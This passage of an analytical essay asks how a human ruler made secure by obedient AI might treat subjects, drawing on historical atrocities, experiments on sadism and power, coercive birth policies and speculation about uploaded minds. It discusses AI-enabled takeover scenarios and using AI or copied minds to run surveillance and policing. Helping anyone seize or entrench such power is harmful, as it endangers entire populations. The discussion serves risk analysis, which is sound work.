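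The Khmer Rouge, the Communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, did even more damage to its own aims. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died. The leaders wanted to triple rice yields and finance industry with the surplus, but they starved the people who grew the rice. At S-21, their main prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured at least 12,000 prisoners into confessing and naming others. Most of these prisoners were members of the movement or their relatives.

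In 1978, as war approached, the Khmer Rouge leaders killed at least 100,000 people in the region bordering Vietnam because they suspected its officials of treason. Some of those officials escaped to Vietnam, returned with the Vietnamese army and formed the next government. The purge therefore gave the regime's enemy experienced allies, though fear may explain the killings as well as cruelty does.

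### Serfdom and slavery

Serfdom and slavery lasted much longer than any of these campaigns. When Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, landlords held more than 20 million serfs. Herd thinks the landlords were mostly selfish, seldom sadistic, and often at their worst when facing financial ruin. He says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI systems.

Better evidence also indicates that profit played a large role. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018), find that abolition raised farm productivity and industrial output and improved peasants' nutrition. Under serfdom, a landlord could demand more whenever his serfs produced more, so they had little reason to increase their output. This made the country poorer, but a landlord was still better off with unpaid labour than without it.

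Some landlords' cruelty was of no use to them. In 1768 a court found the noblewoman Darya Saltykova guilty of killing 38 serfs, whose labour she thereby lost. Officials had ignored complaints about her for years, but Catherine the Great eventually had her imprisoned for life, which nobody could do to a ruler with complete power.

American slavery was profitable too. In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated that typical cotton plantations earned between 4.5% and 8% a year, about as much as other investments. Anderson and Tollison (1985) use the economics of property rights to explain how this system differed from forced labour in socialist states. A camp boss who worked a prisoner to death could ask for another, while a planter who did the same in 1860 might lose someone he had bought for more than $1,000. Planters still whipped people to make them work faster and sold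 children away from their parents, because both could be profitable. But they had a financial reason to keep people alive, which a ruler who needed no workers would lack.

Profit explains less of the cruelty in America than in the Congo. Most white Southern families owned no slaves, yet many of them defended slavery. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in 1935 that even badly paid white workers received a "psychological wage" from ranking above Black people. After abolition, white mobs lynched more than 4,000 Black people in the South between 1877 and 1950. Landowners still wanted cheap and frightened labour, so this violence was sometimes useful to them. But mobs often tortured their victims in front of large crowds, and some spectators bought photographs afterwards.

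Delaware is a small test of whether slave owners wanted only money. In late 1861, Abraham Lincoln proposed paying about $400 for each of the state's roughly 1,800 slaves. His supporters there dropped the plan because they did not have the votes. The price may have been too low, but opponents also objected that freed people might become their political equals. If they also wanted to keep their status, a fair price might not have been enough to persuade them.

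### What would be left for a safe and rich ruler?

| Case | Stated purpose | Return to the ruler | Cruelty left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's terror | Destroying hidden enemies | Possibly fewer rivals, but a weaker army | Much of it, unless he sincerely saw enemies everywhere |
| Soviet camps | Isolating enemies and developing remote regions | Cheap gold for a time, and many nearly useless projects | Some, though false reports hid the losses |
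| Soviet famine | Feeding cities and paying for industry | Foreign machinery and control of the villages | Stopping starving people from leaving |
| Great Leap famine | Rapid industrialisation | Almost none | Punishing those who reported the failure |
| Leopold's Congo | Trade and "civilisation" | At least 220 million francs | Little by Leopold, more by his officers |
| Murder of the Jews | Defence against an imaginary enemy | Stolen property, but a loss of needed workers | Almost all of it |
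| Khmer Rouge | A self-sufficient Communist society | A few years of power | Most of it, though the leaders feared treason |
| Russian serfdom | Supporting the nobility and public order | Unpaid labour and dues | Torture and killing by some landlords |
| American slavery | A supposedly natural racial order | Profits similar to other investments | Humiliation and violence beyond what the work required |

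Herd's argument is strong in the case of Leopold, and for much of serfdom and slavery, because a ruler whose machines produced everything would not need forced labour. It is weaker where rulers ignored the truth or acted on fears that had little to do with the real danger. A ruler like Stalin might have perfect security and still not believe in it. The murder of the Jews is stronger evidence against the argument, since wealth would not have removed the motive and would have made the loss of workers unimportant.

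These cases are famous for their cruelty, so they cannot show how common such rulers would be. Russian serfdom and American slavery went on for more than two centuries and brought serf owners and slaveholders an income throughout. The Nazi and Khmer Rouge killings lasted only a few years before foreign armies stopped them. The killings were also mostly attempts to get rid of people, and a ruler who succeeded in that would have nobody left to control. But cruelty that damaged a regime was dangerous because the regime had enemies able to take advantage, so a ruler without such enemies could keep it up for as long as he wanted.

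## Who reaches absolute power, and what power does to them

A cruel ruler may have been cruel before he took power, or holding power may have made him so. Suppose 1% of people would hurt others for pleasure if nothing stopped them, and the struggle for power raises their share among rulers to 10%. If power then makes one in twenty of the other rulers cruel, 14.5% end up cruel. Picking rulers by lottery would lower this to about 6%, most of them made cruel by power.

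### Does the struggle for power favour cruel people?

Anyone rising to the top of a dictatorship will sometimes have to choose between hurting someone and giving up a promotion. People who refuse to denounce a friend lose promotions to those who will, and because such choices come up many times, few scrupulous people reach the top.

However, being willing to hurt people is different from enjoying it, and enjoying it can make power harder to win. A boxer has to be willing to hit people, but one who loved hitting them might neglect his own defense. Politicians also need allies, and people will be slow to make deals with someone known for humiliating others for fun. He may also use too many resources to win. If an office is worth 100 units of resources to each of two rivals, and one would give up another 20 just to see the other lose, he can outbid his rival this time but will have less left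 for the next contest.

People who enjoy hurting others may make up for any disadvantage in reaching power by trying harder, or by looking for jobs that let them do harm. Some cruel men also cooperate well for as long as they need to. Stalin rose in the 1920s largely by giving party posts to men who then owed him their careers, and he had many of them shot in the 1930s.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that the selection of leaders must mostly reward competence, and he guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. Ruthenis thinks even this may be too high if evil means actively wanting people to suffer, and expects the climb to power to select mainly for callousness. Herd guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the share among those who reach absolute power might be 10%. None of these estimates comes from measurements,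 and others have guessed that between 5% and 50% of people value suffering for its own sake.

Habryka's guess and Herd's are compatible. Picking one person from Russia's roughly 145 million takes about 27 successive halvings of the population. Narrowing the choice to the most evil tenth takes just over three, which leaves about 24 for competence, luck and everything else. Raising the share of people with more sadism than empathy from 1% to 10% also takes only about three and a half. Competence could therefore matter far more than cruelty, as Habryka says, and one ruler in ten could still have more sadism than empathy.

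AI might weaken the part of the struggle for power that screens out people who cooperate badly. In the takeovers that Forethought describes, a head of state or chief executive must first persuade others to give him the post, but after that he may need almost no human help. A cruel leader would have to hide his cruelty only until he controlled the AI systems, whereas Stalin depended on colleagues throughout his rise.

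### Rating rulers from a distance

Researchers can rarely give a ruler a personality test, so they usually ask people who have watched him. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, provided by more than 1,800 scholars. About six scholars rated each candidate, answering two questions for each trait. Nai and Toros compared 14 right-wing leaders whom observers often call autocrats, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán and Trump, with the other candidates.

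| Average score, from 0 to 4 | The 14 "autocrats" | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism (manipulativeness) | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The gap in psychopathy shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 points when the comparison is with other right-wing candidates. This may partly reflect the politics of the raters, who leaned slightly left on average. Narcissism is also common among politicians who are not autocrats. Emmanuel Macron, for example, scored above 3.5.

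A more serious weakness is that the scholars could judge these leaders only by their public behaviour. A leader who jails journalists will look callous whether he likes doing it or thinks he has to do it to survive. The ratings therefore cannot test Habryka's idea that much of a leader's apparent evil comes from the demands of his office. Nai and Toros point out that experts and undergraduates gave similar ratings in an earlier study, *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump* (Nai and Maier, 2019), but the two groups may agree because they read the same news. *Nuclear psychopathy* (2025), which estimates the psychopathic traits of Cold War leaders, also relies on expert ratings.

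The 14 leaders had all competed in elections, so the comparison leaves out men like Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un. The scholars also did not rate sadism. Putin had the highest score of the 14 for emotional stability, and according to the University of Amsterdam (2020), he scored relatively high on strategic planning. These scores fit Habryka's emphasis on competence, but they don't rule out cruelty.

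### How many people harm others for nothing?

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tested whether people will hurt someone when they gain nothing by it. They had 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earn money by evaluating advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of their decisions when the partner could tell what had happened, and in 39.4% when random losses helped to hide what they had done.

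Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this mainly to pleasure in being nasty, but they acknowledge that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews later experiments that suggest fear explains much of the harm. In a one-round version, 25.8% of players destroyed money when they could hide it and 10% when they could not. More than half of those who did so in secret expected to lose their own money. In another game, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave him unable to strike back. The attack rate was 77.8% when both players could do this, but nobody attacked when only one could.

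One-sided games, in which the victim cannot retaliate, come closest to the position of a secure ruler. In four such experiments, zero, 4%, about 11% and 15.5% of players harmed the other person. This supports Herd's view that safety would remove much of the reason for cruelty. It also suggests that a minority would do some harm anyway, but the 11% or so who destroyed a stranger's money were not necessarily all sadists. The sums were small, and some players may have been curious or bored. In one experiment, players did much less damage when they had something else to do.

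Many of these games also let people choose only between doing harm and doing nothing. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) tested a version in which Slovak adults could also be kind, and found less destruction than in a similar sample without that choice. A ruler can always choose to be kind, so he would probably choose harm less often than the usual games suggest.

Bauer and colleagues' main experiment, with 795 Slovak students, tested whether people behave worse in groups. Each student could pay to destroy money belonging to someone who had left the student's own money alone. Only 4% did so when acting alone. The figure rose to 13% when the experimenters drew one group member's decision at random and nobody learned whose it was. But when groups of three had to talk and agree, only 2% chose destruction. Among groups in which most members had favoured destruction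 on their own, 89% decided against it after talking. The researchers repeated the comparison between acting alone and having one's decision hidden in a group with two large samples of adults, and found the same increase.

Dictators have usually had to persuade at least a few colleagues to go along with their crimes. A ruler with obedient AI systems could act without persuading anyone, which would remove the chance that a colleague would talk him out of it. But he also could not tell himself that someone else had made the decision, unless he left it to the AI systems.

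Hardship also seems to make people nastier. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23% of those from better areas. Herd would expect this, since he thinks people soften when they are no longer under pressure. But people can also be hostile without hardship or danger. In a one-sided game with more than 400 Americans, both Republicans and Democrats did more damage when they learned the other player's party. In another experiment, people who had just won a competition destroyed more of the losers' money than fellow losers did. A ruler who had just won a struggle for power might feel the same way about the people he had beaten.

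### When the victim cannot fight back

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tried to identify people who enjoy harming others, rather than those who merely do it. They asked 71 psychology students to choose between killing live bugs in a converted coffee grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning toilets and enduring icy water. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs themselves, and those who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to do so. Among the high scorers, those who believed they had killed bugs also reported more pleasure than those who did not.

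In a second study, another 71 students played a game against an opponent whom they could blast with loud noise. The opponent was fictitious and never blasted them back. When blasting was easy, students who scored high for either sadism or psychopathy used more noise. The more sadistic students also tended to turn up the noise after learning that the opponent would not retaliate. Other students had to finish a dull counting task before each blast, and sadism was the only trait that predicted which of them would do the task.

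This last result is weak. Only 39 students had to do the counting task. After Buckels and colleagues allowed for the other traits, a link at least this strong would appear about 8% of the time even if sadism made no difference. The preference for killing bugs was also not statistically significant without their adjustments for sex and fear of bugs. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes a later study with similar tasks, in which psychopathy was the strongest predictor of pleasure in cruelty.

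The general link between sadism and aggression has better support. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies of 2,255 people, in which those who scored higher for sadism were more aggressive, even towards innocent targets. Their pleasure depended on believing that the target had suffered, and they tended to feel worse afterwards. If this is also true of rulers, a sadistic ruler would get little satisfaction from the subjects Habryka imagines, at least if he knew they felt no pain.

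A ruler with obedient machines could hurt people without doing any dull work first. His position is therefore more like that of the students who could blast people easily, among whom psychopathy predicted aggression at least as well as sadism did. A psychopathic ruler who wanted nothing from his subjects might still hurt them on a whim, because it would take no effort.

### What power does to ordinary people

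Assigning power at random lets experimenters study its effects separately from the kind of person who seeks it. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others must accept the result. The researchers recruited people from a Swiss university and randomly assigned them to be leaders or followers, according to Government Executive (2014). Leaders could choose options that gave themselves more but left less for the group as a whole. In a study of 478 people, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers or more discretion.

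A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and whose testosterone was high before the game. A follow-up by Mead and co-authors (2018) found that power made people with high testosterone feel more entitled to exploit others. Mead also stresses that not everyone misuses power.

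The leaders in Bendahan's games took money they could keep, which is evidence of greed, but a ruler who already owned nearly everything would have little use for more. The experiments are relevant to cruelty only if power also weakens the restraint that stops people from hurting others for pleasure or revenge. That is possible, but the games did not test it.

Power may also make some people behave better. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 173 working adults and an experiment with 102 undergraduates. Both measured how much people cared about being fair, generous and compassionate, which the paper calls moral identity. The undergraduates wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, which would run out if people took too much. Those who had written about an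 ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one took about 5.5. In the survey, feeling powerful was likewise associated with more selfishness in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

This is hard to reconcile with Bendahan's finding that honest leaders became corrupt too. The results may differ because DeCelles and colleagues had students remember power for a few minutes, while Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real control over other people's money and watched them for longer. A ruler's position is more like that of Bendahan's leaders, so it would be risky to rely on his good character at the start.

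Research on how feeling powerful affects people also has a poor replication record. In 2010, a well-known experiment with 42 people reported that standing in a dominant pose raised their testosterone and made them take more risks. In 2015, other researchers repeated it with 200 people and found that the pose made people feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or behaviour. This does not refute Bendahan and colleagues, who did not rely on poses, but their result on testosterone needs a direct replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

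### Rulers who inherited their power

Hereditary rulers offer a partial test of whether the struggle for power selects for cruel people, because most of them inherited their power. If that struggle were the main source of cruel rulers, hereditary rulers should be much gentler than usurpers. Herd looked for hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure, and thought about half of them had ruled well. He thought the others had fallen under the influence of nobles and neglected everyone else. This is one man's impression, and it may be influenced by the old story of the good king with wicked advisers, which kings and loyal subjects both had reasons to tell.

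Leopold II became indifferent to mass death in the Congo even though he did not have to struggle for the Belgian throne. But he exploited the Congo mainly for money, so his case does not show that rulers who gain power without a struggle are often sadists.

For much of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Ottoman princes fought for the throne, and the winner had his brothers killed. Mehmed III had 19 brothers strangled when he became sultan in 1595. In the seventeenth century, the throne began to pass to the oldest man in the family, and princes spent their early lives confined to the palace. This ended much of the killing among brothers, but it did not always produce mild rulers. Murad IV became sultan in 1623, aged 11, and later had people executed for smoking, partly because he feared that coffee houses, where men smoked and talked, encouraged rebellion.

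Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, inherited the throne in 1972 at 16. He later gave up most of his powers and prepared the country for elections, though nobody had forced him to. But while he held those powers, his government decided who belonged in the country and, in 1989, ordered people to wear national dress in public. Around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people left or were driven out in the following years.

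Hereditary rulers were also far from secure. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered, a risk of roughly 1% for each year of rule. Many grew up among relatives who might want them dead. Their cruelty could therefore have come from fear, as well as from power or character.

### Towards a better test

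None of this evidence comes from people with secure, absolute power. The students knew that the game would soon end, that experimenters would see the results and that the law still applied outside the laboratory. The strongmen had to worry about voters and rivals, and the kings about their relatives.

The experiments also tested whether people would take or destroy money, kill bugs or blast someone with noise. None tested whether people wanted to control others. A better experiment would randomly choose some participants to rule others for several months and give each ruler a large budget. Rulers could help their subjects, harm them, leave them alone, or pay to read their messages and control their spending. The subjects would have no way to retaliate, and the rulers would make no money from controlling them. If many rulers still paid for control, that would be evidence that some people want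 it for its own sake. But ethics committees would rightly limit how far the experiment could go, and every ruler would know that he would eventually have to give up his power.

Historians could study something closer to absolute power by comparing kings with their younger brothers. Both grew up at the same court, and birth order decided which of them ruled. The best cases would be reigns with no rival claimant or serious foreign threat. Historians would compare how each brother treated servants, prisoners and others who could neither harm nor enrich him. If kings and their brothers behaved much alike before the succession and kings became crueller afterwards, power would be the most likely cause. But kings also had more opportunities to be cruel and more people recording what they did, so historians would have to look for acts that both brothers could have committed and that would have been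 recorded either way.

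## Control of births and of uploaded minds

Over several centuries, most of a ruler's subjects will be people not yet born, unless medicine stops people from dying. A ruler could shape that population by deciding who has children and how many. With technology that does not exist today, he might also turn living people into software.

Governments have controlled births many times, so there is some evidence of what rulers want from doing so and what they get. Nobody has uploaded a mind, so claims about how rulers would control uploaded minds depend on guesses about the technology.

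### Romania's attempt to get more workers

In 1966, Nicolae Ceauşescu's government issued Decree 770, which banned most abortions in Romania. Abortion had been the main method of birth control, and modern contraceptives became almost impossible to get. According to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, a Library of Congress history, the government feared a shortage of workers for industry. Births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967. Police in hospitals watched for illegal abortions, and the state allowed only 28 divorces in 1967, down from 26,000 the year before.

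The boom was brief. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, compare Romania with Bulgaria, a Communist neighbour with similar birth rates before the decree. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they find no large, lasting rise, relative to Bulgaria, in the number of children Romanian women had over their lives. A woman who had an unplanned child in 1968 could take more care to avoid another in 1972.

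By 1983, abortions again outnumbered births, 421,386 to 321,489. The regime responded with monthly gynaecological examinations, and its officials questioned childless couples about their sex lives. The birth rate rose only from 14.3 per 1,000 people in 1983 to 16 in 1985. By then, payments and other incentives for parents cost half as much as the defence budget.

In 1989 Romania had the highest recorded maternal death rate in Europe, 170 per 100,000 live births, and *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* attributes 87% of those deaths to complications of abortion. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites unofficial estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 children ended up abandoned or in institutions, which were dirty and badly understaffed.

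The decree also changed which women had children. Pop-Eleches (2006), in *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children*, found that children born after the ban stayed in school longer and did better at work than those born before it. Educated urban women had been the most likely to have abortions, so their share of births rose. But when he compared children from similar backgrounds, those born after the ban did worse. Births increased for a few years, which gave Ceauşescu more future workers, but on average they were less productive than children of the same background would have been without the decree.

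Ceaușescu's wish for workers explains why he started the policy better than it explains why he kept it for 23 years. In 1965 Romania's population was growing by 6 per 1,000 a year, excluding migration, which was twice the East German rate, and Country Studies calls the regime's response obsessive. The policy did not obviously make him safer either, since the first children born under the decree were 22 when crowds brought him down in December 1989. A ruler with an automated economy would not have to fear a labour shortage, but he might still want more births if he took pride in ruling a large nation.

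### China's limits on births, and their reversal

China's government began its one-child policy in 1979, under Deng Xiaoping, because it thought the country had too many people. Leaders wanted income per person to rise quickly, and with fewer children to feed and teach, the country could invest more of its income in factories and equipment. Enforcement was often brutal. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them under pressure from officials. But births per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, so demographers disagree about how many births the policy prevented.

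The Chinese government later decided that the country had too few children. It allowed all couples two from 2016 and three from 2021, and then began paying parents. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) concludes that relaxing the limits failed because they were no longer keeping births low. Many couples want only one child, raising children is expensive, and women still do most of the work. At current rates, a Chinese woman would have about 0.9 children on average, less than half of what a population needs to replace itself. MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative cites a forecast that the working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100.

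In both countries, officials found it easier to stop a pregnancy than to make people want a child. This matters for a ruler with advanced AI because most of his remaining reasons to manage births would be reasons to reduce them.

### Fewer births in Xinjiang

While the Chinese government was letting most families have more children, it was reducing births among the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities of Xinjiang, where it also built the camps. Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.88 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, according to official figures reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese govt figures show sharp decline in Xinjiang birth rate* (2021). The national rate fell by only about 2 per 1,000.

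The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, studied births in individual counties. Global News reports that births fell by nearly two-thirds in counties with large minority populations and much less in Han Chinese ones, while Han districts of the regional capital, Ürümqi, had a baby boom. Officials had quotas for lowering birth rates and faced punishment if they missed them. According to The Irish Times' *Xinjiang births plummeted after crackdown on Uyghurs, report says*, the institute's researchers found no steeper fall anywhere in 71 years of United Nations data, even during the genocides in Rwanda and Cambodia.

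The Chinese government says it applies one family-planning policy to the whole country, according to JURIST's *Australia think tank says Chinese birth-control policies toward Uyghurs may constitute genocide* (2021). Minorities had previously been allowed more children than Han families, so equal treatment would explain some decline in births. It would not explain why births fell so fast or why people were detained for having too many children. Zenz (2020) documents these detentions and a campaign to fit women with contraceptive devices.

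China's leaders wanted more children elsewhere in the country, so they could not have been limiting Uyghur births to save money on children in general. They may have feared a larger minority population, because officials linked its growth to religious extremism and unrest. They may also have wanted Uyghurs to make up a smaller share of the region's people for its own sake. Either motive would have led to the same quotas. A ruler whose power was secure would still have the second motive, though not the first, and better machines would let him enforce such quotas anywhere.

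### Fewer people, fewer opponents

A ruler could have reason to want a smaller population for safety. Suppose again that one person in a hundred million would use a weapon able to destroy the regime, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year. A population of eight billion would include eighty such people, and the chance that at least one succeeds within a thousand years would be about 55%. With one billion people, there would be ten, and the chance would fall to about 10%.

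A ruler could use low birth rates to shrink the population without fighting or killing anyone. If women everywhere had 0.9 children each, every generation would be less than half as large as the one before, and the fourth would be less than a tenth the size of the first. The process would take about a century. It would work only if people kept dying, so the ruler would also have to keep any cure for ageing from his subjects.

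A ruler who wants fewer subjects may not need to force people to have fewer children. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), estimate that the global birth rate has probably fallen below the level needed to replace the population. Geruso and Spears find that where women's lifetime number of children has fallen low, it has not recovered, and they expect low birth rates to persist. If they are right, the ruler could leave people alone and the population would still shrink. Compulsory sterilisation would shrink it faster but make him many more enemies, which would defeat his purpose if he wanted fewer subjects in order to have fewer enemies.

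A smaller population would not make the ruler safe. Ten dangerous people would still be enough to threaten him, so he would have to keep looking for them. If his surveillance could catch nearly all of those ten, it could probably also catch nearly all of the eighty in a larger population.

### A thousand years of growth

Over very long periods, small differences in growth rates have enormous effects. A population that grows by 1% a year for 1,000 years becomes about 21,000 times as large (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰).

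| Yearly growth | Population after 1,000 years, as a multiple of today's | Starting from 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 0.00004 | 350,000 |
| −0.1% | 0.37 | 2.9 billion |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 22 billion |
| 1% | 21,000 | 168 trillion |

With 168 trillion people, the Earth would have less than one square metre of land per person. In the earlier example, keeping everyone comfortable took a thousandth of the ruler's output. If output stopped growing and the population grew by 1% a year, it would take all of the output in a little under 700 years. Settling other planets could delay this but not prevent it. Even at the speed of light, the volume of space that ships can reach grows only with the cube of time, and a population growing by a steady percentage eventually outgrows that.

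So a ruler who promises every future person a fixed standard of living may be unable to keep that promise, however rich he is. This gives him a reason to limit births that does not depend on fear or malice, and a democracy that lasted long enough might face the same problem.

Present trends point towards a shrinking population, but some groups are still growing. The Amish of North America, a religious community with large families, number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would pass eight billion in less than 300 years. No group has ever kept up such growth for that long. Many of their descendants might leave the community or want smaller families, but a ruler planning for a thousand years could not count on that.

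A cure for ageing would make less difference than one might expect, as long as people had few children. If each generation is *r* times as large as the one before and nobody dies, a first generation of *N* people leads to a total of

*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*),

provided *r* is below 1. If every woman had one child in her whole life, *r* would be about a half and the population would never more than double. If every woman had two, *r* would be 1 and the total would grow without limit, though slowly. With thirty years between generations, it would reach about 34 times its first size after a thousand years. But women who stayed young for centuries might well have more children than women do today.

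Even if limits on births became necessary, a ruler could impose them without anything like Decree 770. He could give each person now alive a permanent share of the world's income and let parents divide their shares among their children. Families that grew quickly would then become poorer without reducing anyone else's income. He would need good records of who owned what, and would not need to police bedrooms or clinics. However, a child in the tenth generation of a large family might have nothing to eat. An indifferent ruler could accept that, but a kind one would have to pay for the child or prevent such births, so he might have more reason to control how many children people had.

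### Breeding people for obedience

A ruler could also try to choose what kind of people are born. Caplan discusses this in *The Totalitarian Threat* and quotes the passage in a post on his blog *Bet On It*, *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. He starts from evidence that genes influence political views. A cautious regime might use genetic tests to bar people inclined to critical thinking from the ruling party. A more ambitious one might sterilise or kill people with the wrong genes, abort their children, or breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. If governments had complete control over babies' genes, he writes, people could become docile and conformist enough to make totalitarian rule stable.

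Caplan is again concerned with secret sceptics inside the party. A ruler who had replaced his officials with machines would gain much less from a docile public.

Breeding for docility might still make the public somewhat safer for him. Animal breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation with the formula

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average and *h*² is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on through their genes. Suppose docility could be measured and *h*² were 0.3. If only the more docile half of each generation had children, those parents would be 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the population would shift by 0.24 standard deviations per generation, or almost one in four generations.

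That shift would have a large effect on the extremes. If the most rebellious 1 in 740 people were dangerous at first, only about 1 in 27,000 would be that rebellious after four generations. In a population of eight billion, their number would fall from about 11 million to 300,000. The ruler would still need police to control them, even after forbidding half of humanity to have children for a century.

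Measuring docility would be harder than doing the arithmetic. Once people knew that only the docile could have children, they would act docile, and the ruler would partly be selecting for skill at pretending. Selecting genes directly would avoid this, but he would first have to know which genes mattered, and hundreds or thousands of them probably have tiny effects. Docile people may also obey anyone who gives them orders, including a usurper. And someone who releases a plague may do so out of despair, or because he believes the world deserves to end, without being rebellious.

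The orphanages in Caplan's scenario have a discouraging precedent in Romania, where children raised by the state had high rates of developmental disability and infectious disease. Patient and capable machines could do much better, but only if the ruler cared how the children turned out. Ceauşescu's government cared much more about increasing births than about looking after the children.

Past governments that tried to influence who had children had other aims. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people whom it considered hereditarily ill, partly to save money and partly because its leaders believed in racial improvement. In 1984 Lee Kuan Yew's government in Singapore gave some children of university-educated mothers priority in school admissions, and offered poor women with little education cash to be sterilised. Lee wanted a cleverer workforce. The school scheme was very unpopular, and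 the government dropped it in 1985.

A ruler who did not need clever workers could use genetic selection to make people obedient without losing anything he valued. This would suit a ruler who wanted to remake ordinary people, as Stalin and Mao did in Caplan's account. Selection would take longer than terror, but children born with the character he wanted would not have to be frightened into it.

### What uploading would involve

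In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how uploading might work. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them. Software would reconstruct the network of nerve cells from the images, and a computer would run a working model of it. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not show everything a cell does.

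In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that uploading might be feasible by the middle of this century. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that human-level AI designed from scratch will come first. If so, by the time a ruler could upload anyone, he would already have machines that work as well as people, and he would have no use for uploads as ordinary workers.

Population growth would be much more urgent for uploads than for people with bodies. If an upload and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains that in a free market people would keep making copies until an upload's wage only just paid for the computer it ran on. Any government, including a democracy, would have to limit copying if it wanted uploads to live better than that. It could do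 so by rationing computers and electricity, without reading anybody's thoughts.

### An heir who thinks like the ruler

In an early post about his chapter (Econlib, 2005), Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian regimes solve the problem of succession. One reader replied that the children of a dynasty's founder are usually less formidable than he was, and that cloning might solve this. But a clone would share only the ruler's genes. He would grow up in a palace, with different memories and perhaps different opinions, whereas an uploaded copy would start with the ruler's memories, grudges and plans.

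The copy would be an exceptionally reliable heir if it woke only after the ruler died, but if it woke while he was alive, it would be a rival that knew all his secrets and wanted his position. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's aims are partly about themselves, so two copies of one person could conflict because each wanted happiness for itself. A ruler who mainly wanted his religion to prevail could therefore trust his copy more than a ruler who mainly wanted to be obeyed could.

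He would also have to decide whether the copy was him. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A ruler who thought the person dies would gain an heir but would still expect to die himself.

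Being uploaded would make a ruler's security depend even more on machines, because whoever controlled the computer could pause him, read his plans or change what he wanted. A careful ruler might keep a copy of his mind in storage and stay in his body for as long as medicine allowed.

### Staff made from copies

A government could also staff its offices with copies of a few loyal people. Shulman describes how it could test one upload exhaustively, put it through staged temptations and examine the software directly. It could then save the mind in that state and copy it billions of times to run the army, the bureaucracy and the police. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work, before its opinions could change.

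This requires people who do not mind being deleted. Some might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, since an almost identical copy carries on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Each resident outside the group could have one such copy watching them. He notes that a government could use these copies to ban dangerous weapons or protect a liberal constitution, but also to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

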